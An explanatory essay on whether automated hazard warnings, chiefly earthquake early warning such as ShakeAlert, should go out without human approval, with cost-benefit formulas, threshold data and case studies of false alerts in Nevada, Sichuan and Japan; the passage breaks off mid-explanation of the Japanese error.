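# When automated warning systems should act before any human approves

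## What a human check costs and what it buys

A public warning system is a chain of sensors, rules, people and communication channels that detects signs of danger and warns the people at risk. Countries run such systems for floods, storms, tsunamis, wildfires, earthquakes and missile attacks. Many use real-time approval, in which an official or a scientist looks at the evidence and must agree to each alert before it goes out. Others use automatic issuance, in which a computer follows a rule fixed in advance to send the alert or start a protective action, such as braking a train, without anyone deciding at that moment.

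Neither automatic release nor human approval suits every danger. Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert places the strong shaking has not yet reached. These alerts are useful only for seconds, so stopping to check one in effect withholds it. A missile alert is also urgent, but a false one can terrify a whole state, as happened in Hawaii in 2018, and a minute of checking might prevent it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how many errors it would catch and how much of the alert's benefit the delay would destroy, both of which designers can roughly estimate.

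### Where the time goes

The time window runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment a warning still helps. Detection, decision, delivery and protective action must all fit within it. In *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Mileti and Sorensen (2015) measure three delays after detection: how long an emergency manager takes to issue the first warning, how long the warning takes to reach people, and how long people then take to start protecting themselves. The last delay is easy to underestimate, because most people who hear a warning look for confirmation and talk to others before they move. A good message shortens this delay but does not remove it.

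Real-time approval lengthens the decision stage, which leaves less time to deliver a warning and act on it. Wu, Beck and Heaton, in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*, put the usual warning time for earthquakes at a few seconds to a minute or so and conclude that human intervention would probably use up too much of it. Simulations of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, produced a first alert after 4 seconds and gave strongly shaken areas up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning. A duty officer who needed 15 seconds to read a screen and approve the alert would use up at least half of that.

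Other hazards leave more time for a human check, and designers have used it. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, sorted existing systems by their degree of automation and found that systems tend to be more automated when there is less time to act. Sudden processes such as debris flows mostly get fully automatic alarms. In the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment prone to debris flows, ground-vibration sensors and radar switch on sirens and red lights when readings pass a threshold, 5 to 15 minutes before the flow arrives. For processes that build up slowly, the system alerts experts when readings pass a threshold, and the experts decide what to do. Preonzo, also in Switzerland, had a system of this kind, with instruments that tracked a moving rock slope for days before about 300,000 cubic metres came down in May 2012.

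How long a decision takes depends partly on how it is organised. Mileti and Sorensen list several causes of delay: incidents at night, floods coming from upstream when it is dry in town, fear of causing panic and fear of being wrong. Written plans, a named substitute for an absent official and fewer decision-makers all speed up the decision. Slow approval may therefore be a reason to fix the procedure before automating it.

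Waiting can also provide more information. One day before the Preonzo slide, readings from ten of twelve sensors pointed to a collapse the next day, a much closer agreement than earlier in the month. But by then the moving rock was destroying the instruments, and Sättele and colleagues estimate that any given sensor had a 40% chance of having failed. An automatic system can also wait for better data. Wu and colleagues note that waiting a while may be the best choice when updates keep arriving and there is still time to finish the protective action.

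### Four roles for a person

People can enter a warning system at four points, and the arguments for each are different.

- **Advance approval.** People approve the rule and its thresholds beforehand, and the machine applies them. The same idea helps where humans still send the message. For dams, Mileti and Sorensen want the operator and the officials responsible for public safety to agree written triggers long before an emergency, so that cloudy new seepage means "prepare to evacuate" and a rapidly enlarging sinkhole means "evacuate".
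- **Real-time approval.** A person must agree to this particular alert before it goes out.
- **Veto.** The alert goes out unless a person objects within a set time.
- **Cancellation.** A person withdraws an alert that has already gone out.

*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps of a five-step scale. The scale was written for weapons, where the machine proposes a target, but the distinction also applies to warning systems. If the official is asleep or unreachable, a system that needs real-time approval sends no alert, even when the danger is real, while a system with a veto sends every alert, including false ones. A veto also delays every alert by the full waiting period, even when nobody uses it, unless someone releases the alert early.

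Having a person cancel false alerts after they go out does not delay the warning. How much harm this prevents depends on how the harm builds up. If a factory stands idle until the all-clear, a quick cancellation prevents most of the loss, but it does not help a driver who has already crashed while fleeing.

Issuing warnings automatically removes only real-time approval. An earthquake alert that no one has approved still follows thresholds that people chose, and people can withdraw it. When there is enough time, they can also have a short period to veto a warning before it goes out.

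### Four outcomes and a threshold

Any decision to alert or stay silent has four possible outcomes. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) defines them for ground shaking, and the same four apply to other dangers.

| | Danger reaches the level warned of | Danger is absent or stays below that level |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert sent in time** | Correct alert | False alert |
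| **No alert, or one too weak or late to help** | Missed alert | Correctly withheld alert |

The number of correctly withheld alerts is a somewhat suspect measure of quality. Minson and colleagues mostly ignore it, since anyone can inflate it by counting smaller and more distant tremors.

The basic rule weighs the other outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the benefit of a timely alert and *C* the cost of a false one. Sending the alert is worthwhile when

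*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Wu and colleagues give the rule in this form and trace it to work by Grasso, Beck and Manfredi in 2007. Minson and colleagues give the example of an imaginary printer whose presses jam in strong shaking. A jam costs $1,000 and an orderly shutdown costs $200 in lost work. A timely alert therefore saves $800 net and a false one wastes $200, so the printer should stop the presses whenever the chance of damaging shaking is above 200/1,000, or 20%. Some authors write the threshold as *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith do so in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* because they count the cost of responding whether or not the danger is real and use *L* for the whole loss. This also gives 20% for the printer, and the two conventions agree as long as each formula is used with its own definitions.

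Different responses to the same earthquake signal can need very different thresholds. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, so it makes sense even at a small probability of shaking. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits such plants at all.

Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed alerts but increases false ones. To measure this tradeoff, Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes across California with a warning system that immediately received each earthquake's final size and location, which is impossible in practice. In the simulation, damage began at shaking of 20% of the acceleration of gravity.

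| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes missed | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% |

For a user whose avoidable damage costs a hundred times as much as the protective action, a 50% alert threshold cut losses by 28% and a 5% threshold cut them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts at the 5% threshold were false.

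None of these errors came from a faulty reading. Shaking at a given place typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two, even when everything about the earthquake's source is known, so a seismologist looking at the same data could not have picked out the false alerts. A human check might help with the glitches that Minson and colleagues left out of their ideal system, such as an alert when no earthquake is happening.

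### Adding the check to the sum

Three more quantities bring the checker in. Let *h* be the share of false alerts that the checker stops, *m* the share of true alerts that the checker wrongly stops, and *d* the share of the benefit that the delay destroys. Measured against sending nothing, which scores zero, the two arrangements are worth:

- automatic issuance: *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*
- checked issuance: *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)*L* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*C*

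In a hypothetical system with *p* = 0.6, *L* = 100, *C* = 50, *h* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.02, automatic issuance scores 60 − 20 = 40. Checked issuance scores 58.8(1 − *d*) − 4, or 54.8 − 58.8*d*. With no delay, the check adds 14.8 to the score. This advantage disappears once *d* reaches 14.8/58.8, when delay has removed about a quarter of the benefit.

If the benefit of acting fell evenly over the warning window, a quarter of it would be lost after 5 seconds of a 20-second earthquake warning. In the Illgraben, losing a quarter would take between 75 seconds and just under 4 minutes. An officer already at the screen might manage a check in that time, but one called from bed would not. At Preonzo it would take many hours. Real benefits seldom fall evenly, however. Wu and colleagues point out that some protective actions are worth much less if they are incomplete, so a short delay can remove nearly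 all the benefit when it leaves too little time to finish.

The answer depends a good deal on the inputs. If *p* rises to 0.9 and the other inputs stay the same, the check is worthwhile only while delay removes less than about 2.5% of the benefit, since there are few false alerts left to catch. If *p* is 0.6 and a false alert is ten times as harmful (*C* = 500), automatic issuance scores −140, which is worse than silence, while checked issuance still beats silence until delay removes about a third of the benefit. A missile alert based on doubtful evidence is in roughly this position.

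A human check also helps when the evidence is weak. At *p* = 0.2 and the original costs, issuing an alert automatically loses 20, so a sensible automatic rule would send nothing. A checked alert is worth 11.6 before accounting for delay. A person who can tell true signals from false ones lets the system respond to evidence too weak for an automatic alert. At Preonzo, the designers set the thresholds low because crossing one only summoned experts. Sättele, Krautblatter and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting rock slope failure*, recommend combining such low thresholds with experts who have limited tolerance for risk.

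None of this makes *h* equal to 1. On 6 May 2012 most of the Preonzo sensors pointed to a collapse the next day, and an evacuation went ahead on 7 May. The slope did not collapse until 15 May. The decision-makers had days to think and many instruments on the slope, and they still acted on a false signal, though this was quite possibly the right choice given the readings. A checker who has only the machine's data will tend to repeat its errors. For *h* to be high, the checker needs other information, such as a reading from a second instrument, a telephone call to someone on the spot, or knowledge that a test is under way.

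### What the formula leaves out

False alerts may reduce people's trust, as well as wasting money and frightening them. In principle that loss belongs in *C*, but it is hard to measure, and specialists disagree about its size. Sättele and colleagues build a fall in compliance into their model, while Mileti and Sorensen call the cry-wolf effect a myth, especially when officials explain the error. Roulston and Smith show how much a loss of trust could change the best alert threshold. They assume that people's willingness to respond rises in step with the threshold and that forecast probabilities of every size are equally common. Under these assumptions, the best threshold is about 58% even when responding costs almost nothing, whereas the basic rule would put it near zero. The 58% figure is close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for its early warnings at the time. The match is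 suggestive at most, since Roulston and Smith chose the trust curve for its simplicity and say the true one is poorly understood.

The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide where a single error can do irreversible harm. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) modeled a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. Average losses were lowest when the system warned on 8% of the quiet days, but keeping the worst monthly totals as low as possible required warnings on 23% of them. A lower alert threshold is therefore better for avoiding extreme losses, at least where a false alert costs little, as in Stephenson's model. If a false alert could itself set off something irreversible, such as a retaliatory missile launch, avoiding extreme losses requires more checking.

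Finally, a positive *h* requires a checker who actually checks. Someone who approves everything has *h* = 0 and *m* = 0, so checked issuance in the worked example scores 40 − 60*d*, which is below automatic issuance for any delay. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, a habit known as automation bias. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, reject a short veto period on the ground that it strengthens this bias and leaves no room for doubt. The argument is about choosing targets, but a warning officer with ten seconds to object is in much the same position.

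## Earthquake alerts on the US West Coast: no time for a person

ShakeAlert is the earthquake early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs it with universities and companies. Its computers publish the alerts, and nobody reviews them before they reach phones. USGS and the three states' emergency agencies set the minimum thresholds for alerts in advance. According to USGS's *Event Review Files*, people review the messages afterwards if the system estimated the earthquake at magnitude 4.0 or more.

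### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 km a second and usually do little harm, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 km a second and carry most of the strong shaking. Data links are much faster than either, so a message sent when sensors detect the first P waves can reach a city before the S waves do.

McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, describe the software that went live in March 2024, which takes in data from about 1,400 seismic stations. Kohler, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert 2.0*, give more detail on how its detection programs worked in the previous version. An alert goes through seven steps:

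1. A station triggers when its signal suddenly rises well above its recent average.
2. A program named EPIC looks for triggers at four or more stations that a single earthquake could explain. It tries possible locations on a grid and keeps the one that best fits the arrival times.
3. EPIC estimates the magnitude from how far the ground moved in the first few seconds of the P wave. Another program, FinDer, compares the pattern of shaking across the network with templates for faults of different lengths, so it can follow a rupture as it spreads.
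4. The Solution Aggregator combines the estimates. If FinDer's magnitude is above 6.0 and larger than EPIC's, it uses FinDer's alone. In very large earthquakes it also draws on satellite positioning, which shows how far the ground has shifted.
5. A further program predicts how strong the shaking will be at each distance from the source.
6. The Decision Module runs quality tests, compares the magnitude and predicted shaking with the thresholds, and publishes the message if it passes.
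7. The WEA system, phone apps and other operators deliver the alert or start an automatic action, such as slowing a train.

The computers repeat these steps as new data arrive, so the alert area can grow while the earthquake is still going on.

The predictions use the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale (MMI), which grades the shaking at a particular place. Level 3 is weak, 4 is light, 5 is moderate and 6 is strong. Intensity varies from place to place in the same earthquake, unlike magnitude, which describes the size of the whole earthquake.

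Where stations are dense, the first message usually goes out 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins. Delivery over a fast internet connection can take less than a second. McGuire and colleagues report delivery times of 2 to 5 seconds for MyShake, California's free warning app, and 4 seconds to tens of seconds for WEA, although the WEA figure dates from 2019, before later upgrades. People then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

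Alerts come later where stations are sparse, as they did in Nevada on 9 December 2024, when a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City. According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2024), the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. No station within 100 km of the epicentre was reporting, so the P waves probably took most of that time to reach the sensors. By then the strong shaking had spread 58 km. Carson City had about 2 seconds before it arrived, Reno about 6, and South Lake Tahoe, just inside California, about 8.

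Those figures don't include the time needed to deliver an alert. If a WEA message took at least 4 seconds, as in 2019, it could not have reached Carson City before the S waves, and people in South Lake Tahoe would have had at most 4 seconds of warning. The system's magnitude estimate was good, at 5.7 in the first message and 5.8 twenty seconds later. The shaking was only light in all three cities, so the delay probably did little harm.

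### Why nobody checks the alert first

In their 2019 paper on accuracy, Minson and colleagues call real-time human oversight of earthquake alerts "impossible" because earthquakes develop and their waves travel too quickly for anyone to approve an alert in time.

The magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in December 2022 shows how little time there is for human review, even in a case that McGuire and colleagues count among the system's successes. The first message went out after 7.5 seconds, and places that later had very severe shaking (MMI 8) got between 0 and 12 seconds of warning, before subtracting delivery time. A ten-second review would have cut that to 2 seconds at most.

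A reviewer would also have had little evidence to judge by. A first message may be based on four stations, some with less than a second of useful data. At Ferndale the system first estimated magnitude 5.6, then raised its estimate to 6.2 by 12 seconds after the start. A seismologist asked to approve the first estimate could not have known it was too low, because the waves that showed this had not yet reached enough sensors. In the earlier formula, *d* is high because the delay removes most of the benefit, and *h* is low because the check catches few errors. A reviewer would be more useful against technical faults, such as the one that later caused an alert for a Nevada earthquake that never happened, but would still need several seconds to spot them.

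Version 3 instead has an automatic delay for distant places, called the Alert Pause. EPIC's early magnitudes tend to be too high, which makes the alert area too large. For the first 5 seconds after the initial message, the software therefore alerts nobody more than 100 km from the epicentre or the estimated fault. It then alerts the full area that the latest estimate supports. In May 2023 the system first estimated the magnitude of an earthquake near Prattville, in northern California, at 6.4. Five seconds later the estimate had fallen to 5.5, and the pause had prevented an unnecessary WEA message to Sacramento.

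This delay does little harm because the people it affects have time to spare. S waves take almost 30 seconds to travel 100 km. In replays of two magnitude 7.1 earthquakes, people beyond the pause radius had at least about 20 seconds before strong shaking, even with the pause.

The case against human review is therefore strongest near the epicentre. In a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, the area of predicted MMI 4 shaking extends about 300 km, and S waves take more than 80 seconds to travel that far. McGuire and colleagues see no need to send alerts to places 200 to 500 km away in the first few seconds. A seismologist could in principle check those alerts first, but places that far away are rarely in danger, so neither the alerts nor the check would achieve much.

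### What a perfect algorithm would still get wrong

Faster computers and more stations would reduce some of these errors, but two limits would remain. One is the variability of shaking, which caused errors even in the ideal system that Minson and colleagues simulated in 2019. When that system sent an alert whenever its best prediction reached the level at which a user would suffer damage, the results, leaving out correctly withheld alerts, were:

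| Shaking that causes damage | Missed alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the acceleration of gravity | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 20% of the acceleration of gravity | 63% | 25% | 11% |

Missed alerts are so common because small earthquakes far outnumber large ones. Each step down in magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes but only halves the shaking. There will therefore always be many earthquakes expected to fall just short of the damage level, and a few of them shake some places much harder than predicted. In the simulation, only about 0.05% of earthquakes were expected to exceed the 20% level. Few of the others exceeded it, but those that did still outnumbered the system's correct alerts.

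Real systems also make errors in estimating an earthquake's source, including its magnitude. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, the predicted ground acceleration can be under 4% of gravity if the system underestimates the magnitude by half a unit, and over 10% if it overestimates it by the same amount.

The other limit is that the alert has to go out while the rupture is still growing. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, assume that nobody can tell from the first moments whether an earthquake will stop at magnitude 5 or reach magnitude 8. They cite evidence that small and large ruptures begin alike. During the magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan in 2011, the Japanese system's magnitude estimate rose as the fault broke and levelled off near 8.

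They then calculated the earliest possible alert from a system with no delays at all. They generously assumed that while an earthquake is still gaining strength, its rupture will last at least twice as long as it has so far. Even so, to predict shaking of 2% of gravity at a distance of 100 km, the system would have to wait about 4 seconds, until it is clear that the earthquake will reach magnitude 6.7. To predict 10% of gravity at 65 km, it would have to wait about 18 seconds, until it is clear that the earthquake will reach magnitude 8. S waves cover 65 km in about 18.6 seconds, so the user would get less than a second of warning.

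These are typical values, and individual places can do better or worse. In the 2018 study's 48,841 recordings, shaking passed the chosen level after the S wave arrived in only 10% to 20% of cases, which would give people extra time. In 35% of recordings, shaking passed 2% of gravity during the P wave, which would leave them less time.

Both limits are reasons to alert at low levels of predicted shaking, at least where the response disrupts little enough to justify the extra false alerts. A low threshold reduces missed alerts. It also lengthens the warning, because the system needs less evidence that the earthquake is large. In USGS's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits*, Men-Andrin Meier, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, gave examples of such responses, including putting down hazardous chemicals and backing away from warehouse racks.

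### Different thresholds for different phones

An alert goes out only if the earthquake's magnitude and the predicted shaking at the user's location both reach set thresholds. The State of California's *Earthquake Warning California* lists the current thresholds for WEA and MyShake, and McGuire and colleagues give those for the alerts that Google builds into Android phones.

| Delivery | Minimum estimated magnitude | Minimum predicted shaking |
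|---|---|---|
| WEA | 5.0 | MMI 4 (light) |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 (weak) |
| Android, silent notice | 4.5 | MMI 3 (weak) |
| Android, loud alert | 4.5 | MMI 5 (moderate) |

The WEA threshold is higher partly for legal reasons. WEA messages go to every capable phone in the area and must meet the federal emergency agency's criteria for an "imminent threat". Kohler and colleagues explain that USGS chose magnitude 5.0 as the smallest earthquake with some potential to cause damage. It set the shaking level at MMI 4 to include people who might experience stronger shaking, to allow for errors and to gain time.

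MyShake reaches only people who have installed it. Public demand helped lower the alert threshold for apps. In 2019, people in Los Angeles complained that the city's warning app had not alerted them during an earthquake. The app had worked as designed, because it was meant to alert only at MMI 4 or more. According to Popular Science, officials announced the next day that they had lowered the level to MMI 3.

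In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022) tested how far below the dangerous level of shaking an alert threshold should be. They judged alerts against maps of the shaking from 143 West Coast earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. For each target level from MMI 4 to 6, they tried different alert thresholds and measured the area and number of people alerted correctly, missed or alerted unnecessarily.

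Setting the threshold equal to the target left out many people who needed an alert, even when the system had the earthquake's size and location right. The software predicts median shaking, so about half of all places at the edge of the alert area will shake harder than predicted. A lower threshold compensates by widening the area. The best thresholds gave the most correct alerts and the longest warnings, and most of their unnecessary alerts went to places where people would probably feel some shaking. Saunders and colleagues call these unnecessary alerts "precautionary", but they are false alerts under the definition used here.

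For the two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, *Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies* reports that alert areas drawn from median predictions would have reached fewer than 20% of the people who had MMI 4 shaking or more. Widening the areas by two standard deviations would have reached over 94%. Saunders reported in a conference abstract that, for the smaller earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, reaching 95% of the 5 million people who had such shaking would have meant also alerting 14 million who had less, so about three in four alerts would have been false.

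Lowering the alert threshold does not always add much warning time. McGuire and colleagues compared warning times at strongly shaken places under different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from MMI 4 to MMI 3 made the alert area three to five times as large but barely lengthened the warnings. Raising it from MMI 4 to MMI 5 shortened them a great deal. With a threshold of MMI 5 and 5 seconds allowed for data transmission and delivery, only about a quarter of strongly shaken places got more than 10 seconds of warning in onshore earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7.

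The difference arises because the alert area grows with the estimated magnitude. The MMI 4 area reaches 100 km once the estimate is 5.6, and the first message in a large earthquake often gives a higher figure than that. The MMI 5 area does not reach that far until the estimate is about 6.7, usually 5 to 10 seconds later. MMI 4 therefore looks like a good choice for WEA. The main arguments for using MMI 3 in MyShake are that it reaches people whose shaking turns out stronger than predicted and that users want to be told. The extra seconds are a weaker argument. Android's loud alert avoids many needless alarms but will often come late to the people who most need it.

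Minson, Cochran and colleagues (2022) point out in *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* that local ground conditions and the mix of likely earthquakes affect accuracy, so alert criteria would have to vary from place to place to give everyone the same performance.

### Test results, old and new

The best-known error rates for ShakeAlert are old. They come from before the public rollout, when Kohler and colleagues tested version 2.0 on recordings of past earthquakes and other signals that might cause errors. For earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more, the false alert rate was 8% and the system missed 16% of earthquakes. For magnitude 3.5 or more, the figures were 10% and 36.7%. The tests included only 25 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more, so one more miss would have raised the miss rate for that group by four percentage points. The rates also count whole earthquakes,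 so they don't measure whether the system warned the right places in time.

The West Coast alert system quickly detected the magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Ridgecrest in 2019, but it relied too heavily on EPIC, which looks only at the first few seconds of the P wave, and some data arrived late. About 25% to 30% of the places that had strong shaking (MMI 6) could have received a useful warning. No place with shaking of MMI 7 or more could have received one, even if alerts had been delivered instantly.

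USGS has since added tests that focus on people in danger. One measures the share of strongly shaken places that get at least 10 seconds of warning. Another measures how many alerts at the WEA level come before shaking that people would clearly notice. A program that alerted everyone would do well on the first test and badly on the second, so developers look for changes that raise the first score without lowering the second much.

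Version 3 does much better in replays of large earthquakes. With the dense station data from the magnitude 7.1 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan in 2016, it gave at least 10 seconds of warning to most places with MMI 7 shaking and to 95% of those with MMI 6. Its shaking predictions were close to right on average, though individual predictions were typically off by about three-quarters of an intensity level. But the replays leave out transmission and delivery, which usually take about 5 seconds, and assume that no data go missing. Early warning also still helps least where the shaking is worst. In the onshore test earthquakes, about 70% of places with MMI 8 to 10 lay within roughly 30 km of the epicentre, where alerts generally come too late.

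McGuire and colleagues also conclude from the replays that operators could send fewer alerts, without hurting performance in large earthquakes, by raising their magnitude thresholds to about 5.5. The first message in a large earthquake usually already estimates a magnitude above 5.5, and most alerts with lower estimates are for earthquakes that do no damage. People near smaller earthquakes, some of which do cause damage, would lose their alerts, but they are often too close to get a useful warning anyway. California still lists thresholds of magnitude 4.5 for MyShake and 5.0 for WEA.

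### A million alerts for a distant earthquake

On the morning of 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in Mendocino County, north of San Francisco. ShakeAlert published its first message after 5.5 seconds. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2026) lists how long each place then had before the S waves arrived. These times again exclude the time needed to deliver alerts.

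| Place | Distance from the epicentre | Time left | Shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willits | 12 km | about 0 seconds | Strong (MMI 6) |
| Ukiah | 24 km | about 2 seconds | Moderate (MMI 5) |
| Santa Rosa | 112 km | about 26 seconds | Light (MMI 4) |
| Sacramento | 173 km | not listed | Weak (MMI 3) |

The damage was near the epicentre. Mendocino County's *June 24, 2026 Earthquake* (2026) reported some injuries, no deaths and more than 6,000 residents without power, and FOX LA's *5.6-magnitude earthquake in Mendocino County* (2026) described cracked houses and broken water pipes. Most people who received alerts were much farther away. CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026) reported alerts as far south as Modesto. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reported that MyShake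 alone alerted at least 657,000 people, including many in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord who felt little or nothing.

Robert de Groot, a USGS scientist, told ABC7 San Francisco that the app's low threshold gives people closer to the epicentre more time to react, but also alerts people who may never feel the shaking. He added that an unneeded alert still gives people good practice. The extra time helped few people in this earthquake. Willits and Ukiah were too close for any threshold to make much difference. A town 60 km away would have had roughly 12 seconds, enough for many people to take cover, but the shaking there was probably not dangerous.

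The size of the alert area was partly due to an error in the system's magnitude estimate, which started at 5.7, rose to 6.1 after 16.9 seconds and ended at 5.8. The highest estimate determines how far alerts go, so this one probably reached some people who would not have been alerted if the estimate had been accurate. A seismologist who delayed the alert to let the estimate settle would have seen the estimate become less accurate, because the first figure was the closest to the true magnitude of 5.6.

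People in Oakland suffered only a fright and a few seconds under a table. It is less clear how a series of such alerts affects people's willingness to respond. *How low should we go when warning earthquakes* notes that researchers are only beginning to understand how people react to earthquake alerts and often rely on anecdotes.

Raising the magnitude threshold to 5.5 would not have prevented these alerts, because every estimate that USGS lists was above it. An MMI 4 threshold for the app would have avoided alerting most of the people who felt nothing. It would also have left out some people who would need an alert in a larger earthquake with unexpectedly strong shaking. When the first message went out, 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, nobody could have known that the rupture would stop at magnitude 5.6.

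## False and missed earthquake alerts, 2023 to 2026

The Willits alerts disturbed many people who felt no shaking, but the earthquake was real and the system's estimate of its size was roughly right. Three other alerts between December 2025 and October 2026 were much less accurate. The first was for an earthquake in Nevada that never happened. The other two, in China and Japan, overstated the magnitude of real earthquakes by three units, a difference of about 30,000 times in energy. Computers sent all three without anyone approving them first.

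In February 2023, the earthquake warning system in Android phones misclassified a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye as small, so almost nobody received its loudest alert.

### Nevada: an earthquake made of faults and noise

At 8:07:09 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert published a message about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 23 km east of Carson City. According to the USGS summary, the system predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds later and light shaking in Reno after about 12 seconds. WEA, the MyShake app and phone operating systems all delivered the alert. *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025) reported that it reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles (320 km) away. They probably got it from an app, because the system predicted only weak shaking, below the WEA threshold, even in Sacramento.

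USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to cause concern.

Five stations were enough to pass ShakeAlert's usual test, which requires four. This kind of test works well when stations fail separately, but three of these failed together. If the software had counted stations that share a communications path as one, it would have had only three pieces of evidence and would not have sent an alert.

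News reports disagree about how long the correction took. Fang wrote that USGS cancelled the alert and deleted the earthquake from its website several minutes later. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* (2025) put the cancellation about an hour after the alert, but also reported that the earthquake disappeared from USGS's pages within moments. Both times could be right if Fang's refers to the deletion and FOX Weather's to the USGS post on X announcing that the alerts were cancelled.

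USGS's computers generated their summary at 8:12:10, five minutes after the first message, and it still described a magnitude 5.9 earthquake, so the deletion probably came a little later. Six days afterwards, five members of Congress, Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), wrote to USGS that it had removed the false alert quickly, which also fits a deletion within minutes better than one after an hour. Exactly when the public learned of the error remains uncertain.

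This hardly mattered in Carson City, where anyone who took cover could tell within a minute that no strong shaking had come. But people in the Bay Area would have felt little or nothing from a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, so they depended on USGS to tell them the alert was false.

### Sichuan: wrong for two seconds

At 8:26 a.m. on 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Yibin, in China's Sichuan province. Five seconds later, the Institute of Care-life, a private disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu with its own warning network, sent an alert that gave the magnitude as 7.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) lists the institute's estimates.

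| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 |

The software discarded its estimate of a great earthquake two seconds after announcing it, but the first alert had already gone out. Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) cites reports of panic among many users but does not say how many people the alert reached. The institute apologised the same morning and promised to look for the cause.

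It also argued that some error is inevitable when software estimates an earthquake's size before the earthquake is over. That is true of errors of about half a magnitude unit, but it is a weak defence of an error of three units. The figure of 7.7 was suspect from the start because Minson and colleagues estimate that five seconds of rupture can establish a magnitude of at most about 7.

The estimate then settled 0.8 magnitude units too low. The error harmed no one in Yibin, but the same error in a magnitude 6 earthquake would make the alert area much smaller.

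### Japan: a magnitude no seismometer has ever recorded

The Japan Meteorological Agency's software sends a public earthquake warning when it predicts shaking of "lower 5" or more on a national scale from 0 to 7. At 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, it predicted shaking of up to 7 and warned a region stretching from Hokkaido in the north to central Japan, including Tokyo. CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reported loud alarms on millions of phones. The strongest shaking measured was 1, in the city of Hakodate, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

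According to the agency's first account, 気象庁's *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026), the software placed an earthquake in the Kuril Islands, northeast of Hokkaido, and overestimated its magnitude at 9.9. The real earthquake had a magnitude of 6.9 and occurred about two minutes earlier, 160 km underground, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at the far end of the same island chain.

Two defects combined to produce the warning. To see how, it helps to know that the software uses distance twice:

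1. It works out the magnitude from how far the ground moves at each station. Waves weaken as they travel, so the same movement implies a bigger earthquake if the source is farther away.
2. It predicts the shaking in each town from that magnitude, this time reducing the shaking with distance.

If the software places the source too far away both when it calculates the magnitude and when it forecasts the shaking, the errors largely cancel, because the magnitude comes out too high but the extra distance lowers the predicted shaking. In October the two steps used different sources. TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026) reproduces the agency's map, with separate stars for the real earthquake, the source used to calculate the magnitude and the source used to forecast the shaking. In *错估震级9.9级 日本气象厅再开记者会解释*, 李 and 陈 (2026) reported from the agency's second press conference that the software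 had placed the source farther from Japan than it really was, which may have inflated the magnitude. The software then forecast the shaking as if an earthquake of that size had struck at another point.

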